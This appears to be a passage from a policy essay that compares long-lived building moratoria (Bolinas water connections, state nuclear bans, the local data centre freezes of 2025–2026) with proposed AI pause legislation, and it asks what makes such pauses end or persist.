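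The North Carolina survey errs in the opposite direction. It covered a little over three years, so it could not have recorded a five-year moratorium from beginning to end. Owens also left out freezes that work only by withholding water or sewer connections, such as Maryland's five-year sewer freeze. These may well last longer than others because building a sewage plant takes longer than writing an ordinance.

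The survey's figures are still the best available for an ordinary town that wants a few months to rewrite its zoning. They are less useful for predicting how a national AI pause would end, because no town in the survey was trying to regulate a whole industry. The three fracking and offshore drilling freezes are closer in scale. Two ended in bans and the third lapsed when fuel became expensive, but three well-known cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

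## Why do some temporary moratoria last for decades?

Congress kept its offshore drilling ban in place for 26 years by voting to renew it every year. The utility board in Bolinas, California, has banned new water connections for more than twice as long, and last re-enacted its ban in 1977. The Bolinas ban has no end date and stays in force until the town has enough water. Some AI bills would also pause development until a condition is met. Such pauses tend to last because nobody has to vote to continue them, and the people who want them to end usually can't meet the condition themselves. But in the best-known cases the original problem also persisted, so it is hard to say how much the design prolonged the pause.

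### Bolinas and Cambria

Bolinas is a small coastal town about 30 miles north of San Francisco. A developer once divided several hundred acres there into 6,000 lots and sold them, but few people built on them until the late 1960s. The water system was in poor condition. In 1971 residents who opposed a regional sewer designed for 25,000 people forced a recall election and won control of the utility board. That November the new board declared a water shortage emergency and stopped new connections, according to the Bolinas Community Public Utility District's *The Pacific Legal Foundation Versus BCPUD* (2020), its own history of the dispute. Marin County requires a water connection before it will issue a building permit, so the ban also stopped new houses.

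The board seems to have had two motives. The district says board members were worried about leaks, a lack of storage and the county's issuing of at least 100 building permits in two years. But Harris (1977) wrote in a thesis that the board acted "to halt population growth". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Is 'Remote' in Bolinas* (2003), residents fighting plans for a highway and a harbour had discovered they could control growth by limiting water and sewer permits.

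California's two-year limit on interim ordinances applies to cities and counties, so it did not help the owners of empty lots. The board was a water supplier using its emergency powers under the state's Water Code. A supplier may declare an emergency when ordinary demand would leave too little water for drinking, sanitation and fighting fires.

In July 1977 the board reviewed the ban and passed the resolution that still governs it. *Resolution No. 173* (1977) continues the ban "until, but only until" the district has increased its supply and the emergency is over. The board promised to work towards this with "reasonable expedition", subject to its budget and "the wishes of District voters". In an advisory poll, those voters had just voted 78 to 51 against applying for a $450,000 loan and a matching grant to replace the main pipeline, but the board decided by 3 votes to 2 to apply anyway.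 Two years later it tightened the ban. *Resolution No. 207* (1979) ended the exemptions for owners who had applied for a meter or a building permit before the ban began, and gave them about ten weeks to claim a connection.

In 1982 five property owners, helped by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a non-profit law firm that opposes many land use restrictions, sued for more than $33 million, arguing that the shortage was a pretext. In *Lockary v. Kayfetz*, Judge Wiggins (1990) held that several of their claims, including one for a taking, should go to trial. The owners had submitted affidavits that the district's storage capacity had grown by about 1,100 per cent since the ban began and consumption by about 70 per cent, and that the district had supplied water for swimming pools and given up rights to some sources.

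No jury heard that evidence, because the owners settled for $15,000 each, which the individual defendants' insurers paid. In a parallel state case, a court-appointed engineer advised against lifting the ban, and in November 1991 Judge Hodge found "a solid factual basis" for the emergency. The litigation cost the district more than $1.6 million, about five times its annual budget.

The ban is still in force after 55 years. In *BCPUD Water Moratorium*, the district warns people to consider the ban before buying undeveloped land. In 2023, the board let a local land trust combine two existing connections to supply a trailer park, according to the Point Reyes Light's *Bolinas RVs get water approval* (2023).

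Cambria, a town farther south on the same coast, declared its own emergency in November 2001. The Cambria Community Services District still issues no new water or sewer connections to homes or businesses, according to its *Water Positions and Wait Lists*. About 12 years into the freeze, New Times reported that the district expected to allow some building. It planned to spend $300,000 a year on conservation to save a tenth of the town's water. Consumption and population had both fallen since 2001, and some landowners said the district had exaggerated the shortage to stop growth. The district declared a separate drought emergency in 2014 and later downgraded it, according to New Times' *Cambria switches off its water treatment facility*. Residents could refill their pools again, but owners of empty lots still could not get a connection.

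### State moratoria on nuclear plants

A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. It accepted the state's explanation that its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive to run or have to shut down. Congress had just passed a law to get a permanent waste repository built, but the Court let California decide whether that was enough. The federal government was supposed to start taking waste in 1998. It still has no permanent repository,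 and California's moratorium is now 50 years old.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) counts 14 states that adopted some restriction on new nuclear plants. The US Department of Energy notes that many of these restrictions also depend on whether a permanent disposal site exists. But Minnesota bans new reactors outright, Massachusetts requires a statewide vote among other conditions, and Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval.

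Wisconsin adopted its nuclear moratorium in 1983 and in 2016 became the first state to repeal one. Kentucky followed in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. New Jersey's had been in place since the 1970s (American Nuclear Society, *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, 2026). The country had no permanent repository for nuclear waste on any of these dates. Legislators changed their minds about nuclear power and stopped waiting for the federal government to solve the waste problem. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance attributes the recent repeals to growing demand for electricity, climate goals and the hope of new jobs.

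In March 2026, California, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont were considering repealing their moratoria, and Connecticut had eased its rules for small reactors, according to *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026). A study in Hawaii had recommended keeping the state's moratorium. A New York state senator was planning a bill to stop nuclear projects for two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

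### How courts treat a condition in place of a date

In 1972 voters in Livermore, a growing city east of San Francisco, passed an initiative that stopped all new permits for homes. The ban would end once the schools were no longer overcrowded, the sewage works met regional standards, and the city had enough water to avoid rationing and fight fires. The initiative set no deadline for meeting these conditions. Builders sued and won at trial, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Associated Home Builders v. City of Livermore* (1976).

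Justice Tobriner wrote that a court should begin by estimating how long such a ban will last. It should ask how far the facilities fall short of the standards, whether the city or regional agencies have started improving them, and when that work is likely to finish. Then it can weigh the ban against the interests of everyone affected, including people elsewhere in the region who need housing. The builders had to prove that the ban was unreasonable, but the record contained too little evidence to decide, so Tobriner sent the case back to the trial court. Justice Mosk dissented because he thought the suburb was shutting out everybody who did not already live there.

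Tobriner's approach turns a condition into an estimate of when it will be met. This is sensible for a sewage works, where engineers can estimate when they will finish. A federal judge had reasoned in much the same way about Maryland's sewers a year earlier. The approach is much less useful when nobody has started the work or knows how to do it. If a judge had asked in 1983 when California's nuclear moratorium would end, the best available answer would have been 1998.

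### Why conditions outlast dates

A landowner in Bolinas can't end the ban by building a reservoir for the town, and a company that wants to build a reactor can't open a federal waste repository. People in their position can only wait, sue or campaign for repeal. Developers in Ramapo, by contrast, could build the missing roads and sewers themselves.

The people who could meet the condition for ending a moratorium may have little reason to hurry. The Bolinas board promised progress only if voters wanted it, and those voters already had water and would have to pay for more storage through their bills or taxes. A legal duty might help, but it isn't always enough. The federal government had a legal duty to meet a 1998 deadline for nuclear waste, and it is now 28 years late.

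An end date also changes who has to win a vote. The offshore drilling ban had one, so its opponents needed to defeat it only once. If a ban has no end date, opponents have to pass a repeal, which supporters can block at any stage. The Illinois legislature voted in 2023 to lift the state's nuclear moratorium, but Governor Pritzker vetoed the bill, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). He agreed to a partial repeal later that year and signed the full repeal only at the start of 2026. By then he supported nuclear power enough to order the development of at least two gigawatts of new capacity, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*.

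A long ban can also make some people richer. The economist William Fischel argues in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners vote in local elections largely to protect the value of their homes. A house is most families' largest asset, and they cannot insure it against a fall in local prices. New building may lower those prices, and most of the people who would live in the new houses can't vote in those elections because they live elsewhere.

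Bolinas fits this argument well. In the 1981 election, candidates who supported the ban beat its opponents by two to one. Owners can sometimes sell a water permit if their house falls into the sea or becomes uninhabitable, and in 2003 one permit sold at auction for $265,000. Large homes cost less than $20,000 in 1975, but by 2000 the average home was worth about $465,000. Prices also rose steeply elsewhere in coastal California, so the ban explains only part of that increase. The permit's price is better evidence of the ban's effect, since nobody would pay $265,000 for a permit that the district would issue to any applicant. The Los Angeles Times described the rise in house prices as an unintended consequence that made the town unaffordable for the farmers and hippies who lived there in 1971. Even so, anyone who owns a house there now has a financial reason to keep the ban.

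Fischel's argument doesn't explain the nuclear moratoria, because few voters owned anything that became more valuable when a state stopped approving reactors. A simpler explanation is that American utilities ordered almost no reactors for three decades after 1978, so keeping the moratoria did little harm and hardly anyone had a reason to campaign for repeal. Most of the repeals came after interest in building reactors had returned.

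### Did the bans last because the problems did?

A ban may also last for decades because the problem behind it persists, and there is good evidence of this in Bolinas. In 1977 the board estimated that it needed storage for 160 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), or 120 if it repaired all its pipes. The two reservoirs the district later built hold 56 acre-feet together. The district had started with only a few small, leaky tanks, so storage could grow by 1,100 per cent and still be inadequate.

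In January 2009, after three years of drought, one of the reservoirs was empty and the district imposed mandatory rationing for the first time, as it told the county in *Water Supply Status* (2010). State health officials had also made the ban a condition of the district's permit to supply water, so the board could not have ended it by a vote alone during the litigation. Cambria also almost ran out of water, in 2021, and asked residents to cut their use by 40 per cent, according to the Paso Robles Daily News.

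But a shortage can also persist because nobody wants to pay to end it. One test is whether officials turned down extra supplies they could have afforded. The evidence from Bolinas is mixed. Voters opposed borrowing for a new pipeline, and the owners who sued said the district had given up water rights, but the board applied for the loan and built the reservoirs.

Two neighbouring towns provide a rough comparison with Bolinas. In spring 2010, Inverness reported to the county that it had met local needs even in dry years, and Stinson Beach reported that it had not needed the drought plan it adopted in 2009. Both may have better sources of water than Bolinas; Stinson Beach has wells. But Stinson Beach was also planning a new well and a treatment plant, and had raised its water rates to pay for such improvements. An engineer's estimate of the cost of making Bolinas's supply equally reliable would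 help show whether the town lacked water or was unwilling to pay for it.

Another test is whether the people waiting could have paid for more water. The district reported a backlog of about 250 people when the owners sued in 1982. If each had paid a tenth of the 2003 auction price, they would have raised about $6.6 million. By comparison, the district's largest project, a sewage plant, cost $1.8 million in the 1970s, or roughly $6 million in 2003 money. If $6.6 million would have bought enough storage for everyone on the list and the board still refused, a lack of water would not explain the ban. But a continuing shortage probably does explain why the ban lasted if the creek could not supply more at any price, or if regulators would not allow it.

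Six states repealed their nuclear moratoria while the waste still had no permanent disposal site, so an unsolved problem does not by itself keep a moratorium in place. The best evidence against open-ended conditions would be a town that ended its water shortage but kept its ban. Neither Bolinas nor Cambria is a clear example, because both have run short of water in dry years even without new customers.

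## What has happened to the data centre moratoria of 2025 and 2026?

Most of the moratoria are still in force. American towns and counties have adopted several hundred since the start of 2025, typically for six months or a year, so by December 2026 only the earlier ones had reached the end of their first term. Some of those ended with new zoning rules. Councils extended others, sometimes after receiving the study they had asked for.

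### How many there are

*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the highest recent count, 632 jurisdictions that had paused data centres. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, published the tracker on 10 September. The 632 are fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. GatherGov compiles its list from meeting records rather than from ordinances, so "several hundred" is a safer description than 632.

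Other counts are much lower, partly because they are older and partly because they measure different things. Bommarito lists 222 moratoria for April 2026, about 207 of which cover data centres. Deseret News (2026) reported 69 for the same month. Bommarito includes some moratoria that officials had only proposed, while the tracker behind the Deseret News figure counts only those in force.

Local governments have been adopting moratoria at a faster rate, though the total number is less clear. Of the moratoria that Bommarito could date, local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. A few places, including St. Charles, Missouri, have banned data centres permanently (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center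 moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026).

Moratoria also spread between neighbouring communities. About 34 Michigan communities adopted or considered one between November 2025 and April 2026, after developers had identified at least 16 possible sites in the state. Bommarito reports that Northville's community development director said the city had watched its neighbours and wanted to act early. Bommarito also points out that a developer blocked in one town will often try the next, giving that town its own reason for a freeze.

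### Statewide bills

By May 2026, moratorium bills were pending in at least 12 states, according to a count by the research group Good Jobs First cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Few made much progress. A South Dakota committee shelved one bill, and Michigan's governor said she opposed any effort to block data centres (Kiowa County Press, *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*, 2026).

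Maine's legislature passed a bill in April that would have stopped permits for data centres larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, and its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Exemptions weaken a moratorium, but Mills vetoed this one because it had no exemption for a project in Jay, a town that has struggled since its mill closed (Newsday (2026)).

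New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). For a year, the bill would stop the state's environment department from issuing permits for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It would exempt projects already under construction (Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*). Most moratoria leave permanent rules for later, but this bill also includes some, such as environmental assessments, new electricity and water rates, and labour protections (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

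Governor Kathy Hochul acted first with a narrower measure, Executive Order 62, which she signed on 14 July. It pauses state environmental permits for a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. It was the first statewide data centre moratorium in the country, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). By then, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid. The legislature's bill had still not reached Hochul's desk at the start of December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). A 30-megawatt data centre is therefore exempt from the state's pause unless she signs the bill.

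### Which moratoria ended and which continued

| Place | First term | What happened | Were the rules ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, Michigan | 90 days | City lifted it in under five weeks | Yes, a new zoning district |
| Coweta County, Georgia | 180 days | Ordinance replaced it in December 2025 | Yes |
| Social Circle, Georgia | 90 days from September 2025 | One extension; permit rules replaced it in January 2026 | Slightly late |
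| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days from July 2025 | Three extensions, to 26 September 2026 | No; draft under review |
| Cherokee County, Georgia | 30 days from July 2026 | 180 more days | No; staff still researching |
| Baltimore County, Maryland | February 2026 to 1 January 2027 at the latest | One more year | Recommendations drafted, no law adopted |
| Lake County, Florida | To the end of 2026 | Six more months, to June 2027 | No |
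| Palm Springs, California | 45 days | 22 months and 15 days more | Partly drafted |
| San Joaquin County, California | 45 days | 10 months and 15 days more | No; more study |
| Mendocino County, California | Not established | Extended to 2028 | Not established |

The table makes extensions look more common than they are, because a moratorium that lapses quietly rarely makes the news. Most of the table's extensions come from news stories about a council's vote, while all three completed moratoria come from Bommarito's archive of official documents. The archive is also the source for the lapses in Douglas and Troup counties in Georgia.

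The completed cases are also a biased sample. The median moratorium in Bommarito's data lasts a year, so a typical one adopted in the spring of 2026 could have ended by December only if officials wrote the rules quickly or gave up. Mason, Coweta County and Social Circle show that a local government can write data centre rules in a few months, but not how many governments will.

DeKalb County has been much slower. It stopped accepting applications after a developer proposed a million-square-foot data centre campus in Ellenwood, near Atlanta. Planners then began work on five classes of data centre, each with its own rules on location. In June 2026 commissioners voted 5–2 to extend the moratorium by another 100 days while they reviewed the proposed rules on siting, design and environmental impact, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026). The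 extension brought the moratorium, originally set at 100 days, to more than 14 months.

Officials sometimes plan an extension in advance, so an extension does not always mean that they have fallen behind. Cherokee County's commissioners said from the start that they planned to extend their 30-day freeze in August, and they voted unanimously to do so. The county had no data centre ordinance and no pending applications (WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026)). The 30-day freeze was a holding measure, much like the 45-day one that California allows, and the commissioners did not expect to have rules by the end of it.

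California limits moratoria to two years, which a city or county can reach through one long extension or two shorter ones. Palm Springs took the long extension on 30 September. Its planning director said the city intended to rescind the moratorium when it passed its new zoning code, and that staff had already written a definition of data centres and begun deciding which zones might allow them (Ramirez (2026), *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*). San Joaquin County took a shorter extension, for the largest data centres only (Manteca Bulletin, *Supervisors extend data center moratorium to allow more study*). Its supervisors will have to hold another hearing and find another four-fifths majority if they want the second year. Palm Springs needs no further vote to keep its moratorium for the full two years, and is relying on its staff to finish early. Mendocino County's supervisors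 exempted projects under 3 megawatts, and their moratorium's 2028 end date suggests that they also took the long extension.

Lake County's commissioners wanted time to develop local rules, but they had another reason to extend their moratorium. The new date carries it past the next session of Florida's legislature, and one commissioner, in a statement thanking colleagues for the 27 October vote, raised the concern that new state laws might limit local control over where data centres go. That commissioner already wanted "a complete & total ban" but said most of the commission preferred a moratorium for now, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026).

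### Longer pauses after finished studies

Baltimore County's moratorium was better designed than most, because it gave the council a deadline tied to the delivery of a study. In 2024 the council had passed a law that allowed data centres, with some rules on noise and landscaping. On 2 February 2026 it unanimously paused data centre permits and gave its planning board until 1 October to study how to regulate the centres (The BayNet (2026)). The local news site The Banner reported that the pause would end 90 days after the council received the study, and no later than 1 January 2027.

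A task force presented its draft that summer, ahead of schedule. It recommended keeping data centres mainly to industrial areas and banning them on farmland, according to The Banner. The same day, council member David Marks said he would propose extending the moratorium by six months. The proposed extension later grew to a year, and the council passed it on 22 September (Bansil, 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*). Marks told WMAR, a local television station, that the public needed "much more of an opportunity to comment" on a complex subject.

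That is a respectable reason, and the wait may still help Baltimore County write better rules. But the 90-day deadline never had any effect, because the council that set it could also replace it. A legislature that adopted an AI pause with a similar trigger could replace that trigger too.

Prince George's County, in the Maryland suburbs of Washington, had already finished a study when it extended its pause. It formed a task force after residents protested a plan to turn a closed shopping mall into a huge data centre. In November 2025 the task force recommended community input on permits, agreements to share benefits with local people, and zoning that kept data centres away from homes (Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*). In July 2026 the council extended an earlier pause with a two-year moratorium to give its members more time to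 consider the subject, according to WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026). The Banner reported after the moratorium began that the council had not acted on the task force's recommendations. Minnesota's courts expect a town to move promptly from its study to its rules, and they might well have asked why the county needed two more years.

Even when a council adopts rules, residents may reject them. Frederick County, which has also paused data centres, voted in December 2025 for a data centre zone of about 2,600 acres. The council meant to confine the buildings to one area, but the zone was 1,000 acres larger than the planning commission had recommended. Residents collected more than 20,000 signatures for a referendum on it (News From The States).

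Brookings' July commentary *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Baltimore and Prince George's counties did much of that work. They were slower to choose between supporters and opponents of data centres, and they would still have faced that choice after a longer study.

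### Lawsuits and state limits

Developers have sued over at least four of these moratoria, in Texas, California, Tennessee and North Carolina. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium and Imperial County, California, lost in court, but no judge in either case found that the moratorium had lasted too long or that the county owed compensation.

More of these laws may be vulnerable. Bommarito examined the text of 348 moratoria and found that 59 per cent did not define what they regulated, 77 per cent had no exemptions, and only about one in five contained the detailed findings that courts expect. How much these omissions matter depends on the state. Georgia's courts, for example, have held that a truly temporary moratorium does not have to follow the state's usual zoning procedures, so counties there can adopt one by simple resolution.

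Some states prohibit or limit local moratoria. In 2025, West Virginia passed a law that forbids municipalities to ban or suspend data centre development, the first state law of its kind. Indiana passed a law the same year that prevents local governments from imposing a moratorium on applications already filed. According to Bommarito, Pennsylvania and Virginia prohibit local moratoria of every kind. Virginia's rule dates from 1975, when the state's Supreme Court held that Fairfax County had no power to freeze development applications.

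Virginia's rule matters most because the northern part of the state has about 13 per cent of the world's reported data centre capacity. Loudoun County, at the centre of that cluster, has publicly concluded that it cannot impose a blanket moratorium, and changed its zoning instead. In March 2025 its supervisors ended automatic approval for data centres in key industrial districts and required a special exception for each one. They applied the old rules only to applications accepted before February, so nobody could rush to qualify for those rules after the vote.

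Bommarito regards Loudoun as proof that a county can get new rules without a freeze. The example is good but hard to copy, because Loudoun has decades of experience with data centres and a professional planning staff, while a rural township may be reading its first application. Developers could also keep applying under the old rules while Loudoun drafted the new ones, which a moratorium is meant to prevent.

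### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

Many measures of this type would restrict construction but are not moratoria. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* describes a proposal in Janesville, Wisconsin, to require approval for any development costing more than $450 million, and another in Nevada to require a public vote on data centres in certain areas. Rules like these give voters a veto over individual projects, with no end date and no required study.

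These lopsided results show that opposition is strong where people have organised against data centres. They are weaker evidence of opinion in the rest of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a project has already upset people.

### What the moratoria are for

Most local moratoria are about land, power, water and noise. DeKalb County's resolution cites diesel generator fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and higher electricity bills. Howard County, Maryland, cites community goals, the environment and "long-term fiscal responsibility" in its proposal. Worcester County (2026), on Maryland's coast, paused permits for a year so that staff could write zoning rules. The pause also covered the stations where undersea cables come ashore. In Bommarito's data, the most common reason is that existing zoning codes have no category for a building that uses as much power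 as heavy industry but employs perhaps 100 people.

About 40 of the moratoria on Bommarito's list also apply to cryptocurrency mines, 16 to battery storage and eight to solar farms. Marshall County, Indiana, stopped data centres, solar farms, batteries and carbon capture projects for two years in a single ordinance. A county that stops solar farms and data centres together is worried about large installations on its land rather than what the servers compute.

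The exemptions fit the same explanation. In September, Anne Arundel County, Maryland, chose a 15-month moratorium over an outright ban and let existing data centres expand (Gellman 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Someone trying to slow AI would have little reason to treat new servers in an existing building differently from those in a new one. After DeKalb County extended its moratorium in June, commissioner Nicole Massiah said it "has never been about opposing technology or economic development".

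However, a council's official reasons may not fully reveal its motives, because it has to justify a moratorium by harms that the law recognises. California's courts would probably not accept a general fear of AI as a current and immediate threat to local health or safety, so a council that feared AI would still cite water and noise. Some residents at these meetings surely dislike AI itself, and some campaigners want to stop construction nationally. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a federal bill to do that.

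The moratoria are therefore good evidence of how local governments behave when they suspend building, but weak evidence that the public wants to pause AI. A resident who objects to a noisy data centre next door may not mind a company training the same AI model in another state. A poll with separate questions about local data centres and AI development would be a much better measure of public support for a pause.

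Local moratoria have also not stopped the industry as a whole. According to Deseret News, about 700 large data centres were under construction in the United States in May 2026, and some 3,000 were already operating. A moratorium can stop a particular project. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew its request to rezone land for a $1 billion campus after the township adopted a six-month freeze. But a developer that loses one site can look for another in a county without a moratorium, or in a state that forbids moratoria.

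## What would start and end the pause in each AI proposal?

The two main AI pause bills in Congress would take effect immediately and continue until lawmakers or officials had written new rules. The AI company Anthropic has proposed a much milder pause of two or three months each time a developer finishes a much stronger model. Under other proposals, the pause would begin only once rival companies or countries agreed to join.

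The questions that decided the cases on building moratoria also apply to these proposals: what has to stop, on whose authority, when the pause begins and ends, who is exempt, and who has to do what in the meantime.

### Two public appeals

In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and AI researchers signed an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted the calls for a pause and a moratorium in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

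The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not bind the labs, which kept training. It called for a pause of at least six months, without the latest possible end date that a California council's development freeze has, so even a lab that agreed to all its terms could not have planned when to resume training.

In 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost any mental task. They wanted the prohibition to last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

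Engineers can measure whether Bolinas has enough water, but it is much harder to say how many scientists make a broad consensus or who should declare that the public has bought in. This vagueness hardly matters in a short public statement, but a legislator would have to replace it with something like a vote by an expert panel followed by a referendum. The signatories also said the prohibition should not be lifted before both conditions held, but they did not promise to lift it once they did.

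### The data centre bill

Sanders introduced his data centre bill on 25 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's official copy (2026). The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the country.

A site can count as an AI data centre in two ways. First, it counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the threshold legislators chose in Maine and New York, and either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt pieces. Second, a site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase Sanders left undefined.

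The moratorium would begin the day the bill became law, and nobody could then "commence or proceed" with construction, so work would stop even on partly built projects. The bill has no hardship waiver and no exemption for builders who already hold permits. New York's legislature, by contrast, exempted projects already under construction from its bill.

The ban on upgrades is also unusually strict. Sanders's definition of a data centre includes server racks, so an owner who replaced old racks with faster ones might be breaking the law. A ban this strict makes sense only if the aim is to slow AI itself.

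Before anyone could build again, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that the products are safe and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, partly through policies that prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

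One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. This clause would prevent a good deal of litigation. In Livermore, builders could ask a judge how far the city was from meeting its own conditions for ending the ban on new homes, but under Sanders's bill a developer could not argue in court that Congress had done enough. The drawback is that the moratorium would stay in force if Congress passed every law on the list but left out the sentence ending it.

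A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions are therefore closer to a list of issues for Congress to consider than to requirements for ending the moratorium. In practice, the moratorium would end when majorities in both houses voted to end it and the president agreed, or when Congress overrode a veto.

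The bill gives a regular duty only to the Secretary of Energy, who must publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The reports would cover water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and finances, and the secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to get the information. They would be useful for writing rules about data centres, but would not cover whether AI models were becoming safer or how far Congress had got with its list. Councils in California and Oregon must account for their progress before they extend a freeze, but Congress would not have to. The bill also sets no fine for anyone who builds despite the moratorium.

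The bill does address one weakness of local moratoria, that developers can build elsewhere. From the day it became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of computer hardware for AI data centres, or for training AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Since the United States would not have those laws yet either, the ban would probably cover almost every country at first. The ban is not tied to the end of the moratorium, so it could continue after American construction had resumed.

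Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors said the moratorium would allow time to write strong federal rules. Sanders told reporters he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" already under way. He meant this as a reason for a pause, but it is also a reason to expect a long one, because an unprepared Congress would probably take longer to write the rules.

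### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a second bill on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It combines a permanent ban with a pause.

The ban covers superintelligence, which has two definitions in the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives the first as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

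According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems that take 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The threshold is an imperfect measure of capability because companies keep finding more efficient ways to train. A company could eventually stay below it with a model stronger than those the bill was written to stop.

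It may be hard to tell whether a model falls under the ban or the pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". If the department agreed with him, it might decide that a company's paused model already counted as superintelligence. The department could then never approve the model, even though the company had spent the pause waiting for permission.

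The companies control neither half of the condition for ending the pause. A new cabinet department needs money from Congress and a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A president with those views would have more reason to staff the department quickly and have it issue weak rules than to leave it empty, which would prolong a pause he disliked. Weak rules might be enough, because the sponsors' summary requires the rules to be clear and to ensure safety but sets no measure of safety. A president who wanted to stop AI development could prolong the pause by leaving a few posts unfilled.

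The summary gives neither an end date for the pause nor a deadline for the rules. By contrast, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, but it gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up that programme. Officials can miss a deadline, as the federal government has with nuclear waste, but a company can at least cite it in court.

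Even after the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. They would also have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public. Property owners in Ramapo were in a similar position after 1969, when the town replaced its interim freeze with a special permit requirement.

The superintelligence bill's penalties are much heavier than the daily fines in Plattsburgh's 2018 moratorium. A person who violated or evaded the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

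Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same story described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*), but Trump could still veto the bill.

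### Pauses that wait for others to join

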